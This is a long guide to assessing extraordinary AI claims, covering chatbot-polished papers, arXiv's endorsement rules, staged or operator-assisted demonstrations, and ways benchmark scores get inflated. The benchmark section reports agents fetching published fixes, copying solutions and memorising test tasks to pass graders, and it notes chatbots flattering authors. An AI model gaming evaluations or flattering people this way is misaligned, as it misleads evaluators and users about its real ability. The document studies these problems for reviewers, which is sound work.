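Before chatbots, a fluent paper with the right format and vocabulary usually came from someone who had spent years around people who write such papers. Now anyone can produce one in an afternoon. Data & Society, a research institute, writes that "presentation is now cheap." Polished writing has lost most of its value as evidence, and clumsy writing should also count for less against an author, as Liam Price's proof showed.

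Polish can fool journals too. *Physics Letters B* published an article by Steve Hsu based on an idea from GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim eventually realised that it was wrong, according to Peter Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop*. Oppenheim expects more papers to pass review "because they look technically correct". The specialists didn't entirely agree about this case, as one physicist who commented thought Woit's word for the paper, "nonsense", was too harsh.

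A claimant's confidence used to be weak evidence that they had tested the idea against somebody else's doubts, but now it may come from weeks of encouragement from a chatbot. The first step in eggsyntax's guide is therefore for the claimant to show the work to a different chatbot, with memory and personalisation turned off, and to decide beforehand how much weight to give its answer. The prompt shouldn't reveal that the work is the claimant's own, because models tend to flatter authors. It's also a mistake to take the criticism back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

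A moderator can run the same test on a submission in a couple of minutes. Models rarely give negative verdicts on papers, so a specific objection from one deserves more attention than its approval. One reply to the guide recommends asking a model to search for prior work instead of asking whether the idea is new, since models readily say yes to that question.

The most useful new sign is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv may suspend authors for a year over such references, or over leftover comments from a language model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. These errors take a minute to confirm and show that the author didn't read their own paper closely. They don't prove the result false, but the author probably didn't check the experiments any more carefully than the references.

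Chatbot use on its own is a poor reason for rejection. After people used the guide to mock the whole idea of AI in science, eggsyntax added a note to it. Price's proof and many of the good curl reports came from AI, so rejecting all such work in 2026 would discard a large share of the true claims.

### arXiv's gate

arXiv has dealt with the flood mainly by checking who is submitting. The endorsement rule of January 2026, which requires newcomers to find an established author to vouch for them, was meant to stop a rising tide of fraudulent submissions, the astronomer Ralph Wijers told Jones. Endorsers must have posted papers in the field within the past few years. arXiv tells them to know the person or look at the paper, but they don't have to check that it is correct. They should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field or if the work has no connection with current research.

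Those two grounds for refusal are good signs of whether a claim is true, but an outsider first has to get an endorser to look. One astronomer tells strangers on a web page not to bother asking, because there are too many requests to sort through. Mathematics has stricter rules for automatic endorsement, which requires both an institutional email address and a claim to an earlier paper that a co-author posted, according to *Math Endorsement*. Someone working alone, like Price, would have had neither.

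arXiv made other changes before and after the endorsement rule. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. An outsider's essay proposing a solution to alignment could easily count as a position paper, and would then have to pass the slowest form of review first. In May 2026 arXiv announced the one-year bans, and since 1 October it has limited each author to two submissions a month and three active at a time, as Gault (2026) reports.

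The cap addresses a different problem from the endorsement rule. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks. The limit doesn't affect an outsider with one big claim, who may gain from shorter queues. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In October, the first month under the cap, submissions rose to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

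### Publishing the rejects

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first submission and post the ones they reject on a public page, usually with a reason. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that they had disliked both of the obvious alternatives. Letting weak posts through for readers to vote down made the site worse, and blocking posts quietly meant nobody could catch the moderators' errors. Now anyone can search the page for good posts and challenge a decision by writing to the team or raising it on the site.

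The page only works if people read it, and few volunteers will keep reading a dozen machine-written posts a day. One user who looked reported that "now my eyes hurt", and added that they now respected the moderators more. The page would be more useful as data, because it keeps the rejected work needed to count false dismissals. If specialists judged a random sample, scoring the same posts with Baez's or Aaronson's signs would be a first step towards measuring how well the checklists work.

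The site also advises newcomers to start with something short, because a reader can give useful feedback on a page but not on thousands of words with a serious flaw near the start. One moderator prefers that new users post something concrete and easy to evaluate before they submit fiction, which takes much longer to judge. A funder could likewise ask an unknown applicant with a grand theory to start with its smallest checkable consequence.

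### Do the lists discourage good outsiders?

The second step of eggsyntax's guide tells claimants to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publish its predictions in advance, and run the experiment. Charlie Steiner replied that a lot of real science doesn't look like this. Some researchers build instruments or survey data without a hypothesis, and a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one is still progress. Another reply gave the example of Darwin, whose theory explained existing observations. Steiner also thought the step would sound to its intended readers like an excuse to shut them out.

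Eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people whom a chatbot had fooled would decide that any exception covered them. Offering no exceptions seems right in advice to claimants, but a moderator can still make them, for instance for a theory paper that explains known results better than its rivals. Most extraordinary AI claims don't need an exception, because a claim to train models more cheaply or to beat a benchmark is already a prediction that others can test.

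The guide's list can discourage people, though. One reader recognised their own project in it and felt "crushed and humiliated". They kept working, wrote to experts who never replied, and finally decided to write a paper for peer review because reviewers would at least have to read it. Nobody knows whether that project had merit. It would have been kinder and probably more informative to apply Steiner's own test, which is whether the person knows the state of the art in the field they say they have advanced, or could soon learn what they are missing.

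### One submission

Suppose a grant officer receives a nine-page PDF from a retired engineer with no publications. It describes "coherent resonance training", which he says halves the cost of training a language model and makes the model "aligned by construction". The typesetting is perfect, and the first page mentions Nikola Tesla. A table shows a small model trained this way reaching the same error as one trained normally, in half as many steps. The main formula adds the error to the training time in seconds.

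The officer should ignore the applicant's lack of publications, which the base rate already accounts for, and give no credit for the typesetting. The mention of Tesla and the word "coherent" suggest that a chatbot may have encouraged him, which is a reason to check that a few of the references exist.

A reviewer can dismiss the alignment claim first, because the paper describes no behavior that would distinguish this model from a badly aligned one. The formula has no coefficient to convert seconds into error, so the author either left something out or doesn't understand it. The table is more promising because it reports a result that could have turned out otherwise. But it counts steps, and if each step takes twice as long, the method saves no time. The table also doesn't identify the "ordinary" model, and a badly tuned one would be easy to beat.

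All of this takes about five minutes. With a claim this size starting at around 5%, and faults like these, the officer could reasonably reject it. A better use of two more minutes would be to send him three questions:

1. What result would show that you are wrong, and have you looked for it?
2. What is the best existing method, and how does yours compare when both get the same tuning, data and computing time?
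3. Why hasn't this worked for the people who tried before, and how does your method get past that obstacle?

The first question combines Baez's heaviest penalty with eggsyntax's second step, and the second comes from Heilmeier. Aaronson added the third in the comments under his list. A chatbot can write fluent answers to all of them, so the officer should ask for answers of a few lines, with numbers and names that someone can look up. If the engineer replies that he used 30% less computing time than a tuned version of Adam, averaged over five runs, he has claimed less than before but given the officer something to check. If he sends four more pages about resonance, the officer doesn't need to read further.

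## What does a demonstration prove?

Suppose the retired engineer answers the officer's three questions with a video of his method working, or invites the officer to watch it. A demonstration shows that something happened at least once, under conditions the claimant chose. A single success matters if nobody thought the thing was possible. But most extraordinary claims about AI concern how often a system works or how much help it needs, and a single success is weak evidence for either. Some of the best-documented misleading demonstrations came from Google and Tesla, so demonstrations from well-known companies need checking too.

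### Editing, retakes and chosen tasks

In December 2023 Google published a video in which someone talks to its new model, Gemini, while shuffling cups and holding up a rubber duck. The model seems to watch and reply in real time. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google had given it still images and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini identifies the duck's material after the person squeezes it and remarks that it squeaks. In the actual test, Google told the model in a typed prompt that the duck squeaked.

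*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's own blog, shows the prompts behind the cup game. The person types in the rules and two example swaps with their answers before asking about a third. The prompt for the country-guessing game, which Gemini appears to invent in the video, described the game and included a sample round.

Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video demonstrating Gemini "completely real" because its prompts and responses were real. Gemini did produce those answers, but viewers would have come away believing that it could follow live video and speech. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", and the link to the explanation was in the description, below the "more" button. An American advertising watchdog later opened an inquiry, and Google agreed to unlist the video,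 as BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) explains. The watchdog never ruled on the merits.

Chen also concedes that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confuses it. The trade magazine Assembly reports that Google edited successful responses together. Without knowing how many responses failed, a viewer can't tell whether the system is reliable or succeeded by chance.

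In 2016, Tesla released a video of a self-driving car that Elon Musk wrote had driven with "no human input at all". KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about the filming in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said that the car followed a route the team had mapped in 3D beforehand, that drivers took over during test runs, and that a car trying to park itself hit a fence. He said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system". A concept video is legitimate if it is labeled as one, but this video's caption said the car was driving itself.

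A claimant can also rehearse by choosing the task and deciding what counts as finishing it. In 2024 the startup Cognition presented Devin as the first AI software engineer, with a video of it completing a real job from the freelance site Upwork. 80 Level reported that a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs accused the company of lying. The host argued that the client had asked for instructions on setting up existing code, but Devin wrote code, and that some of the errors it fixed were in files it had apparently created itself. This case is less solid than the other two because it rests mostly on one critic's reading of the video.

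A better guide to the coding agent Devin came from users who recorded its results on 20 tasks over a month. It failed 14, completed 3 and left 3 unclear, and the users couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work. Two of the three successes came early, and a reviewer who saw only those would have been very impressed. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, but any new system could do well in two examples and poorly over a month of ordinary use.

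### Hidden people and borrowed machines

The shopping app Nate promised to use AI to complete purchases on any retail website. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleges in its *Complaint* (2025) that people did the work. According to the SEC, the founder, Albert Saniger, arranged for an employee of one investment fund to buy something through the app. The purchase went through, but contractors, mostly in the Philippines, were processing the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that staff could promptly complete any later orders from those people.

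The fund's employee also rightly asked how often a human had to step in. Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93 to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites its target customers used most. Prosecutors allege that the true rate was effectively zero and that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it, sometimes calling the data a trade secret, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. All of this is alleged, and Saniger pleaded not guilty. The court set a status conference for 5 November 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of such cases.

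Hidden operators are common enough in robotics that a viewer should always ask about them. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) reports that employees elsewhere oversaw many of the conversations, though the robots walked without outside control. Some guests learned this that night, but others didn't. Quartz reported that the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee complained that the people showing him round "refused to say that". The blog The NESS (2024) notes that fully autonomous robots near a crowd would be dangerous, so an operator may be a sensible precaution. A reviewer should therefore ask whether there was an operator and, if so, which actions the operator controlled.

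Watching a demonstration closely doesn't always reveal whether a person is controlling the robot. In December 2025 an Optimus robot in Miami knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. People online guessed that a remote operator had been taking off a headset, but the cause is unknown, according to *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a conference where a humanoid robot hugged its presenter on request while an operator in a headset, just out of the audience's view, controlled every movement.

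University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* reports that a Figure AI robot can tidy a living room by itself. But it also quotes an industry executive who says most humanoids people see are either remotely operated or following very specific paths.

A demonstration can also run on another company's technology. The SEC alleged that the blood-testing company Theranos raised more than $700 million on claims about its own analyzer while processing most samples on modified commercial machines, as Quinn Emanuel recounts. Theranos settled without admitting or denying the allegations. An AI startup could similarly pass questions to someone else's model in secret, as Reflection 70B's developer was accused of doing, though this is disputed. Building a product on another firm's model is respectable when the startup says so, but it doesn't show that the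 startup can train a good model itself.

### The 700 engineers of Builder.ai

When the software company Builder.ai went bankrupt in 2025, news sites reported that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer repeated the story, then interviewed former staff and retracted it in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*. About 15 engineers had built a working code generator on top of GPT and Claude. The company also employed 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries to build customers' apps, and somebody probably confused their work with the code generator. The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast.

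The former staff had a reason to defend the product, because the story was hurting their job prospects. Still, their account is specific, and the viral version was implausible for 2024. A customer would notice a chatbot that took 10 to 30 minutes to reply, and developers in a hurry would have used a language model anyway. The company's real trouble was its accounting. It reportedly had to cut its 2024 revenue estimate from $220 million to about $55 million.

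The product video from April 2024 contains a cut, but former engineers said the system was generating code during the few minutes that were removed. So a cut doesn't prove a video was faked. A reviewer who has read about Nate could easily dismiss a genuine system because "it's probably people", and that accusation needs evidence too.

### Ten takes and twenty trials

If a system works 20% of the time, someone who films ten attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one good take. Retakes matter even more in a video with several scenes. In a six-scene video, the chance that this system gets every scene right on the first take is 1 in 15,625. With ten takes of each scene, the chance of getting a good take of all six is about 50%.

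Suppose a true claim means the system works 90% of the time, and a false one means it works 20% of the time. The best of ten takes will look good for nearly every true claim and 89% of false ones, so its likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. One live success with no retakes has a ratio of 4.5, and three in a row on unrelated inputs have a ratio of 91.

The ratio of 91 assumes an honest test. If one false claimant in twenty has a hidden operator who never fails, false claimants will achieve three successes 5.8% of the time instead of 0.8%, and the ratio drops to about 13. More successes would hardly change it, as with tests that share leaked questions. Ruling out a hidden operator would restore the ratio to 91, so after a few trials a reviewer's time is better spent checking for one than on more trials.

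A longer test helps answer a different question, which is how often the system fails. A system that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twenty trials, so twenty straight successes show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no more than about 14%. One failure in the twenty raises that limit to about 22%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. Twenty trials are enough to distinguish a system that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time, but far too few to show that a robot is safe around children.

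### A live test, step by step

Suppose a small company says that its agent repairs 90% of software bugs without human help, using a model the company trained itself. A reviewer could test this as follows.

1. Write the claim down with the company, including the kinds of bug it covers, the time allowed and what counts as a repair. Someone other than the company should judge the repairs.
2. Fix the number of trials. With twenty bugs and one attempt at each, crashes and timeouts count as failures. If the reviewer's own equipment breaks, a bug from a reserve list replaces the spoiled one before anyone has seen an output.
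3. Choose the inputs on the day. The reviewer might collect 60 bug reports filed that week, from projects the company has no connection with, and draw 20 at random that morning. One or two extra reports should describe a bug that doesn't exist, as a separate check on whether the agent notices.
4. Ask, in writing, which people can see or act on the inputs during the test and which outside models or services the system uses.
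5. Make undisclosed help difficult. The best way is to run the system on the reviewer's machine with the network off. If that's impossible, the reviewer can use an account the company won't recognise, submit the inputs at an hour when its staff are probably asleep, and time each result.
6. Give the same twenty bugs to a cheap existing agent with the same time limit. The judge shouldn't know which system produced which repair.
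7. Report every failure, and keep the inputs, outputs, times, software versions and an uncut recording, so that someone else can mark the test again.

The Nate case shows why the fifth step needs more than one check. An unfamiliar email address would have gotten around the VIP list, but with hundreds of contractors the company could probably have processed twenty surprise orders by hand. Timing the orders might have exposed the manual work, because Saniger allegedly told an investor that the average order took 10 seconds, and the SEC says manual processing took substantially longer. The reviewer would need to time each order until the retailer confirmed it, since an app can display "done" before anyone has bought anything.

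For a robot, the equivalent of switching off the network is disabling every remote connection except the emergency stop. If the company can't do that safely, the reviewer should ask to sit with the operators and record what they do.

People are most likely to skip the sixth step, because the claimant's system is more interesting than the baseline. But twenty successes mean little if a $20 subscription gets nineteen. Suppose that, of 20 bugs, both agents fix 11, only the new one fixes 7, only the old one fixes 1, and neither fixes the last. Only the 8 bugs on which they differ help show which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, the new one would win at least 7 of those 8 about 3.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that the new agent is better, though the scores of 18 and 12 make it look more decisive than it is.

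A claimant could fairly object that prototypes break for trivial reasons, so a real advance might fail in front of a reviewer. Two concessions reduce this risk without weakening the test. The company can rehearse the day before on different bugs to make sure everything runs. It can also narrow the claim beforehand, say to bugs in one programming language, and the reviewer then draws only from those. It can't narrow the claim after seeing which bugs it failed on.

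### After a good result

Even a clean pass doesn't show how much the repairs cost. The agent may have tried each one hundreds of times in the background and shown the reviewer only the best attempt, at a total cost no customer would pay. That isn't cheating unless the company promised a cheap system, but the reviewer should ask for the computing bill for all twenty bugs, including the discarded attempts. A real result can still be very expensive, as GPT-6 Astra's Erdős solutions were.

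Twenty trials in an afternoon can't show what happens with 20,000 customers. Some customers will make unusual requests that weren't in the test pool, and any help the company has disclosed, such as staff who check difficult cases, has to grow with the number of orders. A funder who cares about performance at that scale needs records from some weeks of ordinary use, preferably by customers the company didn't pick.

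The hardest thing for a reviewer to see from outside is why a demonstration succeeded. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that the truck maker Nikola released a video of a prototype that appeared to be driving but was rolling down a slope. Nikola settled without admitting or denying the allegation. An honest company can also be wrong about why its own system works, and credit its training method for what the harness did. To check this here, the reviewer could put an ordinary open-weights model into the company's harness and run the same twenty bugs again.

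## When can a benchmark score be trusted?

A benchmark tests a system on hundreds of tasks, so its score measures reliability far more precisely than an afternoon's test on twenty bugs. But claimants usually run the benchmark themselves and report one number. That number can exceed the system's real ability for several reasons, most of which an honest claimant can miss.

### Questions the system has already seen

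SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A system gets the problem description and the code as it stood before the fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. But the original fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test whether they had memorized the tasks. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Given only the ID of one task, Google's model produced its description and fix.

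Proving that test questions leaked into a model's training data doesn't show how many points the leak added to its score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) flagged 13.8% of 513 sampled questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and estimated that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5 percentage points. This is a rough estimate from a small audit of older models, and a search for matching text can miss paraphrased leaks.

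Two other results suggest that leaks could matter more on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit found 82 tasks so flawed that even the best model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. For example, some of the tests require a function name that the description never mentions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 492 of the 500 tasks without internet access, and it solved 458. Only 418 of the 500 tasks are outside the flawed set, so it must have solved at least 40 flawed ones. Either the model remembered those fixes from training or it was good at guessing what the flawed tests required, and we can't tell which from the score.

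### The best of 27

Suppose a startup has trained 27 variants of a model. Each would average 70% on some benchmark over endless runs, but a single run has a standard error of 1.5 points, so scores typically land a point or two either side of 70. The startup runs each variant once and announces the highest score. On average that will be

true score + 1.5 × *m*

where *m* is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws and 2.00 for 27. The startup will announce about 73%, though none of its variants is better than 70%. A rival whose model really scores 72%, and who ran it once, would lose to the startup about 70% of the time.

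An error of 1.5 points is realistic. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten reruns of one unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6 points, with standard deviations above 1.5.

In practice, variants differ in quality, so picking the best scorer is a sensible way to look for the best model. If the variants' true abilities also vary by 1.5 points, the winner will look about 4.2 points better than the average variant. Half of that lead will be real, so the exaggeration shrinks from 3 points to 2.1. One fresh run of the chosen variant would give a fair score.

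Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found selective reporting at Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Visitors to the site compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a rating much like a chess rating. Developers could test unreleased models there and publish only the score of the one they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

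"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much luck could affect Chatbot Arena scores by submitting two identical copies of one of its research team's own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Simulations by Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing 20 variants at about 50 points, though their summary gives roughly 100 points for only ten. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulations used an arbitrary spread, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap. They do, which is why publishing only the higher score misleads. If those ranges,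 about 20 points either side, are the usual 95% ranges, the best of 27 equally good models would score about 20 points too high.

LMArena is right that the advantage from testing many models before release fades as people cast new votes, but most of the publicity comes on release day. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the site planned to mark the released model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers who criticized it worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

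A developer can also train a model on questions like those in a benchmark. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. An outsider who spends months adjusting prompts and settings against a public test set is doing something similar, even without training on any of its questions.

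### Harness, hosting and computing power

Some scores depend partly on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard harness, and argue that for long tasks the harness often matters more than the model.

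*OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, tested ten models in five harnesses each. The gap between a model's best and worst harness had a median of 8.6 points and a maximum of 15.4. Some of that gap is due to chance. If each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the best and worst of five runs in the same harness would differ by about 3.5 points on average.

Liu and Han measured how much luck affects scores by rerunning unchanged systems, using seven models in three widely used harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed about 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same system. No harness led consistently, and most of the differences they could establish were between 2 and 5 points. But one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led another harness by 14 with a different model.

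These findings are compatible if good harnesses perform similarly and badly connected ones perform very badly. Liu and Han cite a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A reviewer should therefore check how carefully the claimant set up the rival systems, since an outsider has every reason to spend far more time on their own.

A rival model can also score lower because of the company hosting it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes hosts that cut answers short or returned errors, which then counted as wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A project can more easily claim to beat GLM-4.6 if it compares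 its own model with a badly hosted copy.

The amount of computing power a model uses makes a similar difference to its score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on an index of several benchmarks, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Claimants who run their own system at full power and a rival's at low effort can make theirs look better by comparison, even if every number they publish is accurate.

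### When the grader is wrong

A bug in the scoring code can inflate a system's score, as it did for Reflection 70B, but the largest recent audits found that errors mostly push scores down. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks built from public problems, the grader or the question was at fault in 148 of 152 cases. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit.

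Removing questions can account for that entire rise. The audit cut the test from 202 questions to 116, and the original 47.3% is about 96 correct answers, which would already be 82% of 116. For this benchmark the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed every time, so they could hardly find answers that the grader had wrongly accepted. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which checked the whole exam, found a smaller average rise of 7 to 10 points.

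Comparing an outsider's score on a corrected test with an older published score can be misleading. Someone who gets 75% on the repaired physics questions could claim a huge advance over GPT-5.6 Sol's official 47.3%, even though GPT-5.6 Sol gets 78.7% on the repaired questions.

Grading errors can also make a working system look like a failure. On the airline customer service benchmark in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 points below one built for the benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader, which ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general-purpose agent often finished in another way, so HAL graded only 51% of its conversations and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all, the agent's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. An outsider's unconventional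 agent could easily have the same problem, leading reviewers to dismiss a good system.

Liu also found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, which doubled the reported cost in 70 of 134 runs. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks. Even a correct fix can change a ranking. On another leaderboard, new grading code moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major faults in 25.7% of them. Some flags are probably mistaken. On one benchmark, only 58% strictly matched faults that its maintainers had fixed, though the maintainers' list was incomplete. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by nearly 10 points on two coding benchmarks and changed the models' rankings. The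 share of tasks flagged was highest, at 42.2%, for safety and alignment benchmarks, which an outsider claiming to have solved alignment would probably cite.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can sometimes pass a benchmark's grader without doing the work. When Liu and Han let agents use the web in early runs, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix, so they discarded those runs and cut off network access. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, attracted attention for beating much larger ones on SWE-bench until a developer noticed that a misconfigured test environment had given it access to existing solutions. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

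A system can also pass a benchmark without cheating and still produce work that experts would reject. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who wrote them. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, and after METR adjusted for this strictness, their pass rate for the AI-written changes was still about 24 points below the automated one. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so current ones may do better.

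Stricter tests are hard to write. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Most of the faults cause correct solutions to be rejected, but human reviewers thought the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. For a claim that matters, someone should read a sample of the successful attempts, starting with tasks on which every other system failed.

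### Self-reported scores that hold up

Epoch AI compared the scores that eight established developers gave for their models on GPQA Diamond with the results of its own runs.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
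| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

The developers' figures are on average 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, and none of the differences is statistically significant. (Mistral's figure came from a third party whose result the company endorsed.) Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. But its scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison would detect only gaps of at least about 4 to 6 points and could have missed a developer who published the best of several runs.

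Larger gaps have appeared when developers and testers used different settings. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55%. OpenAI announced scores of 25% or more on FrontierMath for o3 and o3-mini, but Epoch got about 10% and 11%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3 on a different set of problems. A comment from Epoch's side in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* adds that the announcements also included scores of 10% or less. The higher scores might have come from extra computing power, tools or a vote among many answers.

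On coding benchmarks, developers' own scores are 2 to 4% higher than the best results with open-source harnesses, which *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) attributes to choices such as prompts, computing power and picking the best of several candidate answers. These gaps are small compared with Reflection 70B's, but the developers have reputations to protect and expect others to rerun their tests, so their record is a poor guide to how accurately an unknown developer reports scores.

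### What private tests cost

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index based on private, held-out tests from 20% to 40%, saying it wanted to prevent gaming. A rebuilt version released on 27 October raised the share based on private tests or held-out answers to 60%. One of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, keeps its 132 coding tasks private and grades an agent on whether a maintainer would merge its change.

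In the rebuilt index, the best open-weights model fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Open models may have been doing well by fitting public tests, but the index also became harder and covered different work, so the cause of the wider gap is unclear.

Private tests make contamination much less likely, but a developer can still submit many variants and publish only the best score. In the startup example, doing this with 27 variants adds about 3 points. Private tests also depend on the owner keeping developers out, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath.

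When a benchmark's answers are secret, outsiders can't check the marking. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers for CritPt, a physics benchmark, so their experts worked out their own for 56 of its 70 problems. With the original wording, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56, compared with a published 32.3% on all 70. The physicists couldn't trace the disagreement to particular problems because Artificial Analysis, which had published the lower score, didn't release a verdict for each one. Owners sometimes find errors themselves, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Before then, a claimant whose correct answer was marked wrong would have had little evidence for an appeal. Artificial Analysis offers a partial remedy for one of its tests, a public subset calibrated to give similar results to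 the private questions.

Secret questions also make it harder for outsiders to get their systems tested. Whoever holds the questions has to agree to run the system, and popular systems tend to go first. If the system runs only on the outsider's own server, the holder would have to send the questions to a stranger who could save them. Epoch says evaluators may avoid even an established developer's own service for this reason. Open weights solve this problem because the holder can run the model on its own machines. ARC Prize also runs a verification programme for some outside systems. An outsider who keeps the weights secret may be unable to get a credible score.

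### What to ask about any score

1. Which version? The model that the claimant tested should be the one they are offering, and every system in the comparison should have faced the same release of the benchmark, with the same grading code.
2. Which harness? Ask for the code, and ask who set up the rival systems and how long they spent on it.
3. How many attempts? This covers variants trained, runs of each variant and tries at each question. Ask for all the scores, including the bad ones.
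4. What did it cost? The figure should include discarded attempts, and the rival should have had a similar budget.
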